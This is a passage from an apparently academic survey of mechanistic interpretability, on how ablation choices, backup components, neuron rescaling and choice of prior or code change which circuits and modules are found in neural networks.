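Ablation can replace an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and the choice can decide the result. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC perfectly recovered the circuits of two small networks with known algorithms when it used zeros, but did poorly with activations from corrupted prompts. In the benchmark, attribution patching for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small had a distance of 0.03 with values from paired prompts and 0.29 with averages. That comparison favours paired prompts, because Mueller and colleagues also used them for the evaluation.

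Whether ablation shows that a group of neurons matters can depend on what replaces their activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the margin between the options by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24 per cent. But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions changed the margin by 1 per cent at most.

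The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their typical size was 2.53, and they usually differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a constant signal that the rest of the network relies on, while swapping them between questions left that signal in place. Both measurements are correct, but only swapping isolates the effect of the differences between questions. Swapping is more informative for a compression criterion, because a short description can replace a constant neuron with a single number.

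Yavuz also tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that take two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the first step ("Who is the main character?") made the models prefer the intermediate answer, Simba, to the final one, Scar. This switch occurred in 28 of 32 model-question pairs, and never with random neurons. However, activations from an unrelated question also removed 85 to 92 per cent of the margin between the two answers in a typical case, so part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the intermediate one. The experiments are small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each.

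In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined more generally how much circuits depend on the analyst's choices. Mahale varied seven choices, all taken from published software, including the method for scoring edges, the replacement value, the corrupted prompts and the error measure. This gave 15,840 analyses of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then reduced each circuit to a statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread. Two analyses chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) described a widely distributed circuit in early layers, and the next most common (28 per cent) described a sparse one in late layers.

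The median pair of circuits had only 4 per cent of their edges in common. This low overlap is less concerning because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and two circuits of very different sizes cannot share a large percentage of their edges. Given the sizes Mahale reports, 47 per cent of the pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4 per cent even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one.

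In a fairer comparison, between circuits of the same size, the statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits. The discovered circuits contain information about the network, but two competent analysts could still easily disagree about where the behaviour is located. Standardising the error measure, the most influential choice, only lowered the overall rate of disagreement from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent. Different circuits also tended to answer different prompts correctly, so they were not simply equivalent versions of one mechanism.

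Mahale attributes 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size to the combination of replacement value and corrupted prompts. In the edge code, changing the replacement changes the error caused by cutting each edge, and therefore how many edges are worth keeping. The study covers one model and one task.

### Backup components

Ablation can also miss a part because another part takes over when it is removed. GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification has three heads that copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

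The backups can look more important than the heads they replace. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.74 for removing the backups and 0.14 for removing the primary heads. When they held some later components at their original values so that these could not compensate, the effects were 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primary heads.

Restoring parts to a damaged network can give different results from removing parts of an intact one. If either of two heads is enough for the right answer, removing one has no effect, but restoring one after removing both brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, removing one destroys it, and restoring only one after removing both doesn't bring it back. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked attention heads in both ways. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996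 on a grammar task whose paired prompts differ by one word, but only 0.51 on a version of indirect object identification whose paired prompts are less similar. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation on the indirect object task was only 0.15.

Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads, then ranking heads by the increase. This method ranked a backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact network. They also prove that measuring single components in an intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. The method requires knowing the primary heads in advance, and its success rate fell to 40 per cent when the team removed other heads whose loss did similar damage.

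A score computed on weights does not depend on which parts are active, so a block model can group a backup head with its primary head if their connections are similar. A score based on the number of active parts has the same weakness as single ablations, because it does not count dormant backups.

### Combining the two

The framework of Gauderis and colleagues combines compression and ablation by searching for the shortest description whose ablation error stays below a limit. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses a related principle, the information bottleneck, to search for a circuit that is as compressed as possible while still informative about the task. Parameter decomposition with adversarial ablation also combines the two. Finding modules with this approach would require a description of the whole network and an ablation error that covers many behaviours.

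The alternative is to find groups by description length alone and keep ablation as an independent test. The researcher would remove each group, replace its activations with values from other inputs, and compare the damage on many tasks with that from random groups of the same size. Groups also make it feasible to look for backups. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger sets to test, but 12 groups have only 4,096 combinations. Yavuz tested all 4,096 combinations of 12 neurons.

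If removing a compressed group does no damage, the group may have a backup, or the tested inputs may not use it. Joint ablations can test for a backup, and a wider range of inputs can test whether the group is used elsewhere. If neither explanation holds, the group is probably a structural module without its own function, much like the groups in some of Béna and Goodman's networks.

The divided network shows the opposite disagreement. Ablation separates its two jobs, but the block model's code is shorter without groups because the network is so small. In a large network, the same disagreement would more likely mean that the code cannot express the module or that the ablation removed a constant signal, as in Yavuz's first experiment.

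The two can also agree on a misleading result. In the mixed network, both suggest that the jobs are inseparable, but only because both treat single neurons as the parts.

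## Why different decompositions can score equally well

A criterion can find modules only if it scores one division of the network better than the others. Statisticians call an answer identifiable when the criterion and the data determine it uniquely. Decompositions of neural networks are often not identifiable. Rescaling a neuron changes the weights but not the function, so one function can receive many scores. Some distinct causal models fit every possible observation equally well. A network may also contain several mechanisms that can each do the same job, in which case there may be no single right decomposition.

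### Rescaled neurons

A small network illustrates how rescaling a ReLU neuron by a factor of 10 affects a cut. It has inputs u and v, hidden neurons g, h and k, and outputs y and z. Neuron g carries u to y, k carries v to z, and h carries −u to z. The graph is therefore a chain, y–g–u–h–z–k–v, with h in the middle, and every weight has an absolute value of 1. The table gives the normalised cut when h is grouped with u and when it is grouped with z.

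| Weights into and out of h | n-cut, h grouped with u | n-cut, h grouped with z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 1.42 | 0.03 |

All three rows describe the same function, yet the rescaling determines which module h belongs to and makes the network look far more modular. Any ReLU network with at least two hidden layers can be rescaled to bring its n-cut arbitrarily close to zero. Scaling up the weights into the first hidden layer, and scaling down the weights out of it to compensate, means that a cut between the first two hidden layers removes almost none of the total weight.

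Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for being hard to cluster. Training could lower the penalty by rescaling neurons, which would not make the network "more modular in any real sense". They therefore rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias had a norm of √2.

A thresholded block model can even find groups that exist only because of the scaling. Suppose two layers of 16 units are connected by 128 random edges, eight from each unit in the first layer, and every edge has a weight of 1. This graph has no modules. If half of the first layer's units are rescaled so that their outgoing weights fall to 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 removes their 64 edges. Describing the remaining edges takes 211.6 bits without groups and 155.9 bits if the first layer is split into rescaled and unrescaled units. The saving of 55.6 bits is more than eleven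 times what the planted modules saved in a graph of this size.

Approximate Bayesian evidence has the same weakness. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) studies the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution over weights with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The width of the Gaussian depends on the curvature of the loss and on the prior. Rescaling changes the curvature, but a prior that is the same for every weight does not change with it.

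The simplest case is a single neuron, f(x) = c · ReLU(ax). With a = c = 1 and 100 examples at x = 1 with a noise variance of 1, the approximate evidence is highest at a prior precision of 0.50. Rescaling to a = 10 and c = 0.1 leaves the function unchanged, but the best prior precision falls to 0.010 and the log evidence falls by 3.9 nats, which is a factor of 50 in the evidence. Exact evidence does not have this problem, because it averages over all weight settings instead of starting from one.

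The usual remedy is to put every network into a standard form before scoring it. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) starts at the first layer and works upwards, rescaling each hidden neuron's incoming weights to norm 1. Pal and Rai use a family of standard forms that ranges from normalised incoming weights to normalised outgoing weights, with an even balance in between. They prove that the evidence is then the same for all rescaled versions of a network, and they use the evidence to choose among the forms.

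Normalisation gives rescaled copies of a network the same score, but the choice of standard form can still decide the modules. Suppose the weights into and out of h multiply to 4 instead of 1. Setting the incoming weight to 1 makes the outgoing weight 4, so h joins z. Setting the outgoing weight to 1 makes the incoming weight 4, so h joins u. Balancing them makes both weights 2, which is a tie again.

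It seems better to measure something that rescaling cannot change, such as the share of a neuron's input that arrives along each edge on real data. Rescaling does not change rank either, so the description lengths used in parameter decomposition avoid the problem. Renumbering the neurons in a layer also leaves the network the same, but this is harmless because it only renames the members of each group.

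### Causal models that fit the same data

Scores for Bayesian networks produce another kind of tie, which Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024) explain with three variables in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure*. In the chain A → B → C, A and C are related, but not once B is known. The same holds for A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, so the three graphs are Markov equivalent. The graph A → B ← C is not equivalent to them, because there A and C are unrelated until B is known.

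For example, let A be a fair coin toss, let B copy A 90 per cent of the time, and let C copy B 90 per cent of the time. A code built on any of the three equivalent graphs uses 1.94 bits per example. A code built on A → B ← C uses 2.26, because it treats A and C as independent. Over a thousand examples, that code is about 320 bits longer, but no number of examples can distinguish the other three graphs from one another.

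Knowing the order of the variables helps a great deal. If A, B and C come from successive layers, only A → B → C is possible. *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) gives an example with seven edges, where the independences alone fix the direction of two and a known order fixes six. In a feedforward network, the order of the layers fixes every direction. Finding which edges exist was the harder problem with activations, and *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) points out that knowing the order does not settle it.

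Setting B by hand separates all three graphs, because it changes only C in the first chain, only A in the reversed chain, and both when B is the common cause. Setting A would separate only the first chain from the other two. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) shows that, in general, interventions split the equivalence classes into smaller ones, under reasonable assumptions about the experiments. In a neural network, Markov equivalence therefore limits scores that ignore layer order and interventions, but it doesn't limit what a researcher can find out.

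Even a complete causal model does not give a unique description of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a model stays faithful to the network if we change the coordinates of a hidden variable and adjust the functions to match, or if we add a variable that does nothing. Requiring the smallest model would remove the idle variables but would not determine the coordinates, and finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable. Description length can sometimes determine the coordinates, as it does for the sum and difference in the mixed network.

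### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the standard tests when a researcher can check nearly every candidate. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. They then searched for explanations both by starting from parts of the network and working out what they compute, and by starting from candidate algorithms and looking for where the network implements them.

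Researchers ran every possible subnetwork of a network on its own and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each circuit, they then tried to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

Researchers started with two logical formulas for exclusive-or and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they copied the neurons' activations from one input to another and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 mappings from steps to neurons that passed perfectly and could not be reduced further, including some for each formula.

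A second network of the same size has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The number of interpretations is so large partly because continuous activations are forced into two values. For example, one neuron can be labeled NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are on, or NOR, which is 1 only when both are off, depending on where one divides its activations into zeros and ones. Both labels fit because the neuron becomes less active as more inputs are switched on. A description allowing three levels of activation would need only one label.

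The 85 circuits are harder to explain away, but the test they passed is lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right yes-or-no answer, even if its neurons behave quite differently than they do in the intact network.

Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers skipped the larger circuits. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

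In networks with three neurons per layer, training on more tasks at once significantly reduced the number of explanations, up to four logic gates. Adding more gates did not change the number significantly. This suggests that spare capacity causes much of the ambiguity. The result is hard to extrapolate to language models, which have far more tasks to learn but also far more neurons.

The problem also occurs with larger inputs. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

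### What a description-length ranking adds

Méloux and colleagues reject the obvious response of choosing the simplest explanation. They ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node, and report that in their experiments "simplicity or sparsity cannot single out one explanation".

Description length mildly favors the smaller circuit but does not rule out the larger one. An extra neuron needs at least one edge in and one edge out. If the prior gives each edge a one in four chance of belonging to the circuit, including two more edges adds 3.2 bits to the description, so the larger circuit is one ninth as probable as the smaller one. Ten circuits with one extra neuron each would together be slightly more probable than the smallest one.

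We can try ranking formulas for the second network. Méloux and colleagues checked 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and four matched the network, with twelve mappings in total. The table gives the length of each formula under two simple codes that use the same number of bits for every symbol. One code has symbols for the two inputs, AND, OR and NOT. The other replaces NOT with NAND and NOR.

| Formula | Mappings | Bits, code with NOT | Bits, code with NAND and NOR |
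|---|---|---|---|
| not(A and B) and (A or B) | 2 | 18.6 | 18.1 |
| not((A and B) or not(A or B)) | 2 | 20.9 | 18.1 |
| not((A and B) or not(A or B)) and (A or B) | 4 | 30.2 | 28.4 |
| not(((A and B) or not(A or B)) or not(A or B)) | 4 | 32.5 | 28.4 |

Description length narrows the twelve mappings to four, because under either code the two longer formulas take at least 9 more bits than either of the shorter ones. But it cannot reliably choose among those four. The first formula has a shorter description than the second only if the code counts NOT separately. Each of these two formulas also has two mappings of equal length, because either of two neurons can stand for "A or B".

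The remaining explanations are similar, since the two formulas differ only in whether a neuron's high activation stands for a statement or its negation. Méloux and colleagues are right that simplicity does not give a unique answer, but in this example it removes most of the candidates.

### Alternative circuits in language models

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looked for different circuits in GPT-2 with a search that penalised reusing an earlier circuit's edges. On indirect object identification, it found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of their combined edges, close to what chance would produce. Twenty circuits found this way shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them.

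The circuits are less independent than these percentages suggest. The paper also reports that a core of 11 edges, found by intersecting circuits, was enough to get the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. Removing either of the two large circuits from the model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, even though nearly all of the other remained. The competing circuits seem to share a small core but have different supporting edges.

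Three of the core edges were enough for 86.7 per cent accuracy. Without those three, the search found no circuit above 80 per cent for the whole task, though it found good circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately. The paper concludes that no component is indispensable, but the results could equally mean that the task is two tasks and that the core is what they share.

A code that lists a circuit's edges is about 600 bits shorter for the 1,158-edge circuit than for its rival. That difference mostly reflects where each search stopped, although taken literally it would be overwhelming evidence for the 1,158-edge circuit. The same code needs only 42 bits for the three-edge circuit, compared with about 7,200 for the 1,158-edge one. Correcting the three-edge circuit's mistakes takes about 0.57 bits per prompt, so its total description is shorter for up to about 12,700 prompts.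 Description length breaks the tie, but which circuit it favors again depends on the number of prompts.

Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour reduces the ambiguity. When a circuit only had to score the right name higher, the circuits from repeated runs of Edge Pruning overlapped by as little as 6 per cent. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. The paper treats this added stability as only apparent, since the extra edges may serve the general output and not the task. A compression criterion, however, would naturally encode the full output.

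Some differences between circuits come from the search itself. ACDC produced different circuits when researchers changed only the order in which it visited attention heads. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether such differences matter. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Some circuits came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. Edges found only with one kind of token also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most token types recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

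As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules that relied on different components, and their method detected the difference. Their result therefore suggests that many rival circuits are noisy samples of one mechanism. The circuits that Mahale compared were not interchangeable in this way, but Mahale also varied the method of analysis, which Makou and colleagues kept fixed.

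Yavuz counted how often different sets of individual neurons could have the same effect. For each two-step question, Yavuz searched the 12 copied neurons for two subsets that shared no neurons and were each enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. The table includes only questions where copying all 12 changed the preferred answer.

| Model | Questions with two separate sufficient groups | Smallest sufficient group |
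|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Alternatives were much more common when the right answer had a small lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where it led by less than 4 points, and for 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-point cut-off after seeing some of the results. When the lead is small, many small groups of neurons can change the answer. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on the size of the lead, and it does not show that the model has two separate mechanisms for one job. The count may also be too low, because each search covered only 12 preselected neurons.

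### Agreement between training runs

Another way to look for ties is to run one decomposition method twice from different random starting points. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for their parameter decomposition and for transcoders, and compared the runs by mean max cosine similarity.

| Objects compared | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Transcoder latents, trained on each block's output | 0.81 |
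| Transcoder latents, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Subcomponents, direction read | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents, direction written | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, whole rank-one matrix | 0.28 |
| Components made of several subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Rank-one matrices before training | 0.01 |

The figure of 0.81 describes vectors and the figure of 0.28 describes matrices, so the two are not directly comparable. The cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their corresponding directions, so two subcomponents whose directions each match at 0.81 would have a similarity of only 0.66 as matrices. A fairer comparison is between the single directions, at about 0.5, and the transcoders trained on the same kind of target, at 0.44. By that comparison, parameter decomposition is slightly more consistent.

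The drop from 0.81 to 0.44 shows the same pattern as Edge Pruning. A transcoder that must reproduce every block's output is more constrained than one that must reproduce only the final output. Parameter decomposition runs agree only moderately, even though the method must also reproduce the weights.

Moderate agreement between runs doesn't prove that their decompositions are equally good, because training may have stopped at different imperfect solutions. One would need to compare the runs' description lengths to find out. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of optimal decompositions that are all faithful to the network, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs.

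### Does the answer need to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic view, in which two incompatible explanations are both acceptable if they predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

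Some decompositions tie because they describe the same computation in different ways. Changing coordinates or swapping a label for its negation has this effect, and the more convenient description can be used without losing anything. Other ties are between rival circuits, which make different claims about which parts of the network matter, and those claims can have practical consequences. A person who wants to remove an ability from a network needs to know whether some other part can still supply it, and finding one circuit that is sufficient for the ability does not establish this.

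One way to seek a unique answer is to make the tests stricter. Méloux and colleagues recommend requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. Most of their 85 circuits would probably fail, because the test they passed ignored everything outside the circuit. The adversarial masks in parameter decomposition apply a similar requirement. They reduce the number of acceptable answers, but judging by the agreement between runs, more than one may remain.

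Another option is to report a posterior, the probability of each decomposition given the data, instead of a single decomposition. Peixoto's sampler already does this for block models. In the chain y–g–u–h–z–k–v, a posterior would group h with u half the time and with z the other half, which represents the tie better than picking one arbitrarily. The posterior still depends on arbitrary choices in the code. For the formulas in the second exclusive-or network, the code with NOT would give the first formula a probability of 83 per cent, while the code with NAND and NOR would give it 50 per cent.

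No published study seems to have computed a posterior over decompositions of a trained network. Makou and colleagues come closest. They describe repeated extractions as samples from a class of equivalent circuits and recommend keeping the edges that appear in most of them. But an edge's frequency across runs of a greedy search is not its posterior probability, since an edge may appear in most runs only because the search tends to visit it late.

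Redundancy also makes a posterior easy to misread. If two neurons carry the same signal and an explanation may name only one of them, the posterior will give each a probability of one half. This looks like uncertainty about which neuron carries the signal, although the network is fully known and both do. A better set of candidates would include the explanation that names both neurons, even though its description is slightly longer.

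## How the prior and the code change the modules found

In the small exclusive-or network, the probability of the leading formula was either 83 or 50 per cent, depending on whether a symbol for NOT was included. A code for a whole network involves many more such choices. There is a theoretical limit on how much they can change a description's length, but it is too loose to ensure that the same small modules are found whichever code is used.

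### The invariance constant

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. It depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so the lengths of the two shortest programs differ by at most the length of a translator, however long the data are.

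Grünwald and Roos report that, for regular models, the usual statistical codes all match the BIC formula up to a constant that does not depend on the number of examples. In a Bayesian code, this constant includes the term −log w(θ̂), where w(θ̂) is the prior density at the best-fitting parameters.

The constant grows with the number of parameters but not with the amount of data. A uniform prior from −10 to 10 has a tenth of the density of one from −1 to 1, which adds 3.3 bits per parameter. If one division into modules needs 50 more parameters than another, switching to the wider prior lengthens its code by 166 bits more than the other's.

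Even 166 bits would stop mattering with enough data, but a trained network has a fixed set of weights. The noisy two-layer graph from the block-model section shows how this affects small modules. With 12 units per layer, the graph takes 147.3 bits to describe without groups. The table gives its description length with the planted groups under four reasonable codes.

| Code for the groups | Code for the edge counts | Total bits | Saved by grouping |
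|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes, then members | One count per pair of groups | 153.9 | −6.6 |
| One bit per unit | One count per pair of groups | 150.8 | −3.5 |
| One bit per unit | One count for partners, one for the rest | 146.8 | 0.5 |
| Equal halves assumed | One count for partners, one for the rest | 142.5 | 4.8 |

The first code gives odds of about 100 to 1 against the groups, and the last gives odds of 28 to 1 in favour. The last code suits this graph because the graph's groups are equal, and anyone who chose it after seeing the answer should include the bits needed to state that choice in the description length. Stating which of the four codes is in use takes only 2 bits, so the grouped description would still be shorter.

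The choice of code hardly matters in larger graphs. With 32 units per layer, grouping saves 114 bits under the first code and 131 under the last. The gap between these codes grows from 11 bits to 17, but the evidence for the groups grows much faster.

A prior that makes every grouping equally probable still favours some numbers of groups over others. Of the 52 trillion ways to group 20 neurons, only 524,287 have two groups, so the prior probability of two groups is about one in 100 million. The most probable number is eight. Peixoto points out that such a prior favours many groups before any data are seen. He instead makes every number of groups equally probable, then every combination of group sizes for that number, and then every assignment of nodes to groups of those sizes. For the 20 neurons, making the number of groups uniform raises the log prior probability of two groups by 22 bits.

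### The resolution limit

The prior on edge counts causes the opposite error, finding too few groups. Peixoto's example is a graph of 64 separate cliques, each with ten nodes that all connect to one another. The shortest description under a flat prior has 32 groups of two cliques each, even though the 64 groups are obvious in a drawing of the graph.

A flat prior treats the table of edge counts as random and encodes every entry separately. With 64 groups, the table has 2,080 entries, one for each pair of groups and one for each group with itself, and all but 64 of them are zero. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of groups, so at some point another group adds more bits to the table than it saves in encoding the edges.

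A nested prior describes the edge counts between groups with a second block model, which treats each group as a node and each count as a number of edges, and sorts the groups into larger groups. A third block model can describe the second model's counts in the same way, and so on. The table below gives the description lengths in bits, calculated from Peixoto's formulas for a hierarchy that joins groups in pairs at every level.

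| Part of the description | 64 groups | 32 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Which node is in which group | 3,956 | 3,279 |
| Edges, given the counts | 4,332 | 7,326 |
| Counts, flat prior | 4,867 | 2,120 |
| Counts, nested prior | 1,414 | 699 |
| Total, flat prior | 13,155 | 12,725 |
| Total, nested prior | 9,702 | 11,304 |

The flat prior favours the wrong answer by 430 bits, and the nested prior favours the right one by about 1,600. So even a large margin between two descriptions can favour the wrong one if the prior is badly chosen.

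This flat prior limits the block model to roughly √N groups for N nodes, so the smallest group the model can find also grows as √N. Going from 1,000 nodes to 100,000 makes that group ten times larger. Under a nested prior, the same increase makes it less than twice as large, because its size grows only as log N. In a collection of real networks, Peixoto found that average group sizes followed the square-root pattern under the flat prior, but the pattern practically disappeared under the nested one.

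*Local network growth* (2026) reports that the limit distorted a measurement of how the number of groups grows with network size. Under a flat prior, the number of groups grew as network size to the power 0.61, which means about four times as many groups in a network ten times as large. Under a nested prior the power was 1, which means ten times as many.

This matters for neural networks if they contain many small mechanisms, as the results on parameter decomposition suggest they do. The code used for the two-layer graphs also lists an independent count for each pair of groups, so it would have the same problem in a wide network. Nesting doesn't help with the 12-unit graph, though, because its table has only four entries.

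### Imaginary examples in Bayesian networks

The BDeu score in effect adds α imaginary examples to the real ones, spread evenly over all combinations of values. This number, called the equivalent sample size, strongly affects how many arrows the best graph has, even though it is meant to express ignorance about the probabilities and not a belief about which arrows exist.

Silander, Kontkanen and Myllymäki (2012), in *On Sensitivity of the MAP Bayesian Network Structure*, used an exact search on 20 standard data sets, so a poor search cannot explain their results. For data on yeast proteins, with nine variables and 1,484 examples, they could obtain any number of arrows from 0 to the maximum of 36 by changing α. That took absurd values, from 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 34,000. But ordinary values also matter:

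| Data set | Examples | Values of α | Arrows in the best graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 699 | 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 | 12, 13, 14 |
| Adult (census) | 32,561 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 28, 29, 31, 33 |

Across integer values of α from 1 to 10, 19 of the 20 data sets had at least two different best graphs, and three had eight.

The breast cancer result is less alarming than it looks, because raising α from 1.00 to 1.02 adds an arrow to the single best graph but would hardly change a posterior over graphs. Silander and colleagues work out why the arrow appears. Adding it splits the examples into smaller groups, which improves the fit but also adds a penalty. At α = 1.00, the fit improves by 31.95 nats and the penalty is 32.04 nats. At α = 1.02, the improvement is 31.90 nats and the penalty is 31.88 nats. The odds that the arrow is present therefore rise only from 0.91 to 1.02.

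Larger changes in α have a more serious effect, which Steck (2012) explains in *Learning the Bayesian Network Structure*. Two variables can be independent in the real data and in the imaginary data, but dependent when the two are combined. For example, suppose two features are each active in 10 of 100 examples and are exactly independent, so that both are active once. Adding 100 imaginary examples, 25 for each combination, makes the first feature active in 43 per cent of cases when the second is active and in 24 per cent when it is not. With α = 1, BDeu gives odds of about 6 to 1 against an arrow between the features, but with α = 100 it gives odds of 28 to 1 in favour. The effect requires both variables to be skewed, and SAE features are very skewed.

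BDeu has another fault. *Quotient Normalized Maximum Likelihood Criterion for Learning Bayesian Network Structures* (Silander, Leppä-aho and colleagues, 2018) describes a result by Suzuki that when a variable's parents already determine it completely, BDeu still gives a better score for adding further parents that the existing ones determine. Suppose a neuron with two states copies its parent over 100 examples, half of them in each state. With α = 1, adding a duplicate of that parent shortens the description by 1.4 bits, although it cannot improve the prediction. Relations in a feedforward network are usually exact, so such useless arrows could be common.

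Jeffreys' prior avoids this fault, but it can give different scores to Markov equivalent graphs. This matters little when the order of the layers is known.

Ueno (2012), in *Learning networks determined by the ratio of prior and data*, finds that the penalty for an arrow depends on the ratio of α to the number of examples. Running more inputs through a network while keeping α fixed therefore changes the balance between prior and data. However, results are not always sensitive to α. *KG-SoftMAP* (2026) varied α from 0.1 to 10 on three networks with known arrows, while also using a strong prior on the arrows. Accuracy, measured as an F1 score between 0 and 1, changed by at most 0.087, though the result then depends on that other prior.

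### When two pieces of a weight matrix merge

The clustering cost of Bushnaq and colleagues is log₂ k bits to name each active group plus α bits for each piece in it. This α is unrelated to the α in BDeu.

To see what α does, take two single pieces that are each active at s positions, and let c be the chance that one is active given that the other is. Kept apart, they cost 2s(log₂ k + α) bits. Merged, they form a group of rank two that is active wherever either piece is, at (2 − c)s positions, and costs (2 − c)s(log₂ k + 2α). This treats log₂(k − 1) as equal to log₂ k. The merged version is shorter when

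α < [c / (1 − c)] · (log₂ k) / 2,

which is the rule of thumb that Bushnaq and colleagues give for choosing α. With k = 10,000, setting α = 1 merges pairs with c above 0.13, and α = 10 merges pairs with c above 0.60. The first setting joins pieces that are usually active separately, while the second requires them to be active together most of the time. Both settings are easy to defend, and they would produce very different modules.

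The rule leaves out one term of the published cost, the saving from shorter names for the other groups. It is only about 1.44/k bits per name, but the description uses names S times in total, so the saving is 1.44 · S/k bits, or 1.44 times the average number of activations per group. For two pieces that are never active together, this is the only saving, and the only cost is 2αs. They merge when

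α < 0.72 × (average activation count) / s.

Two pieces that each have a hundredth of the average count will therefore merge at any α below 72, even if they are unrelated. In the decomposition of the small language model, an average piece was active at about 2 per cent of positions. By this calculation, unrelated pieces of equal frequency would merge at α = 1 if each is active at fewer than 1.5 per cent of positions, and at α = 10 if each is active at fewer than 0.15 per cent.

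Such merges can also build up. Joining two groups of r unrelated rare pieces each adds 2αr²s bits, while the saving stays at 1.44 times the average count or rises slightly as the list gets shorter. With α = 1 and pieces at a hundredth of the average, groups of eight still merge into groups of sixteen rare mechanisms with no common purpose.

The cause is a naming code that gives common and rare groups equally long names. An efficient code gives shorter names to more common groups, so naming a group with s of the S uses takes log₂(S/s) bits. Merging two equally frequent pieces that are never active together then shortens their name by one bit, which saves 2s bits in total but still adds 2αs bits. They merge when α is below 1, however rare they are.

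The next table shows how often two equally frequent pieces must be active together before they merge, for k = 10,000 and α = 10.

| Activation count, compared with the average | Rule of thumb | Full published cost | Names based on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| One tenth | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| One hundredth | 0.60 | always merge | 0.46 |

The frequency-based code also lowers the threshold for rare pieces, but only a little. This is justified because two rare events that often coincide are stronger evidence of a connection than two common ones. The rule of thumb is accurate for pieces of average frequency but badly wrong for rare ones. It is unclear how much this affected the published groups, since the effect depends on the α that Bushnaq and colleagues used and on how unevenly the activations were distributed.

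### Varying the prior

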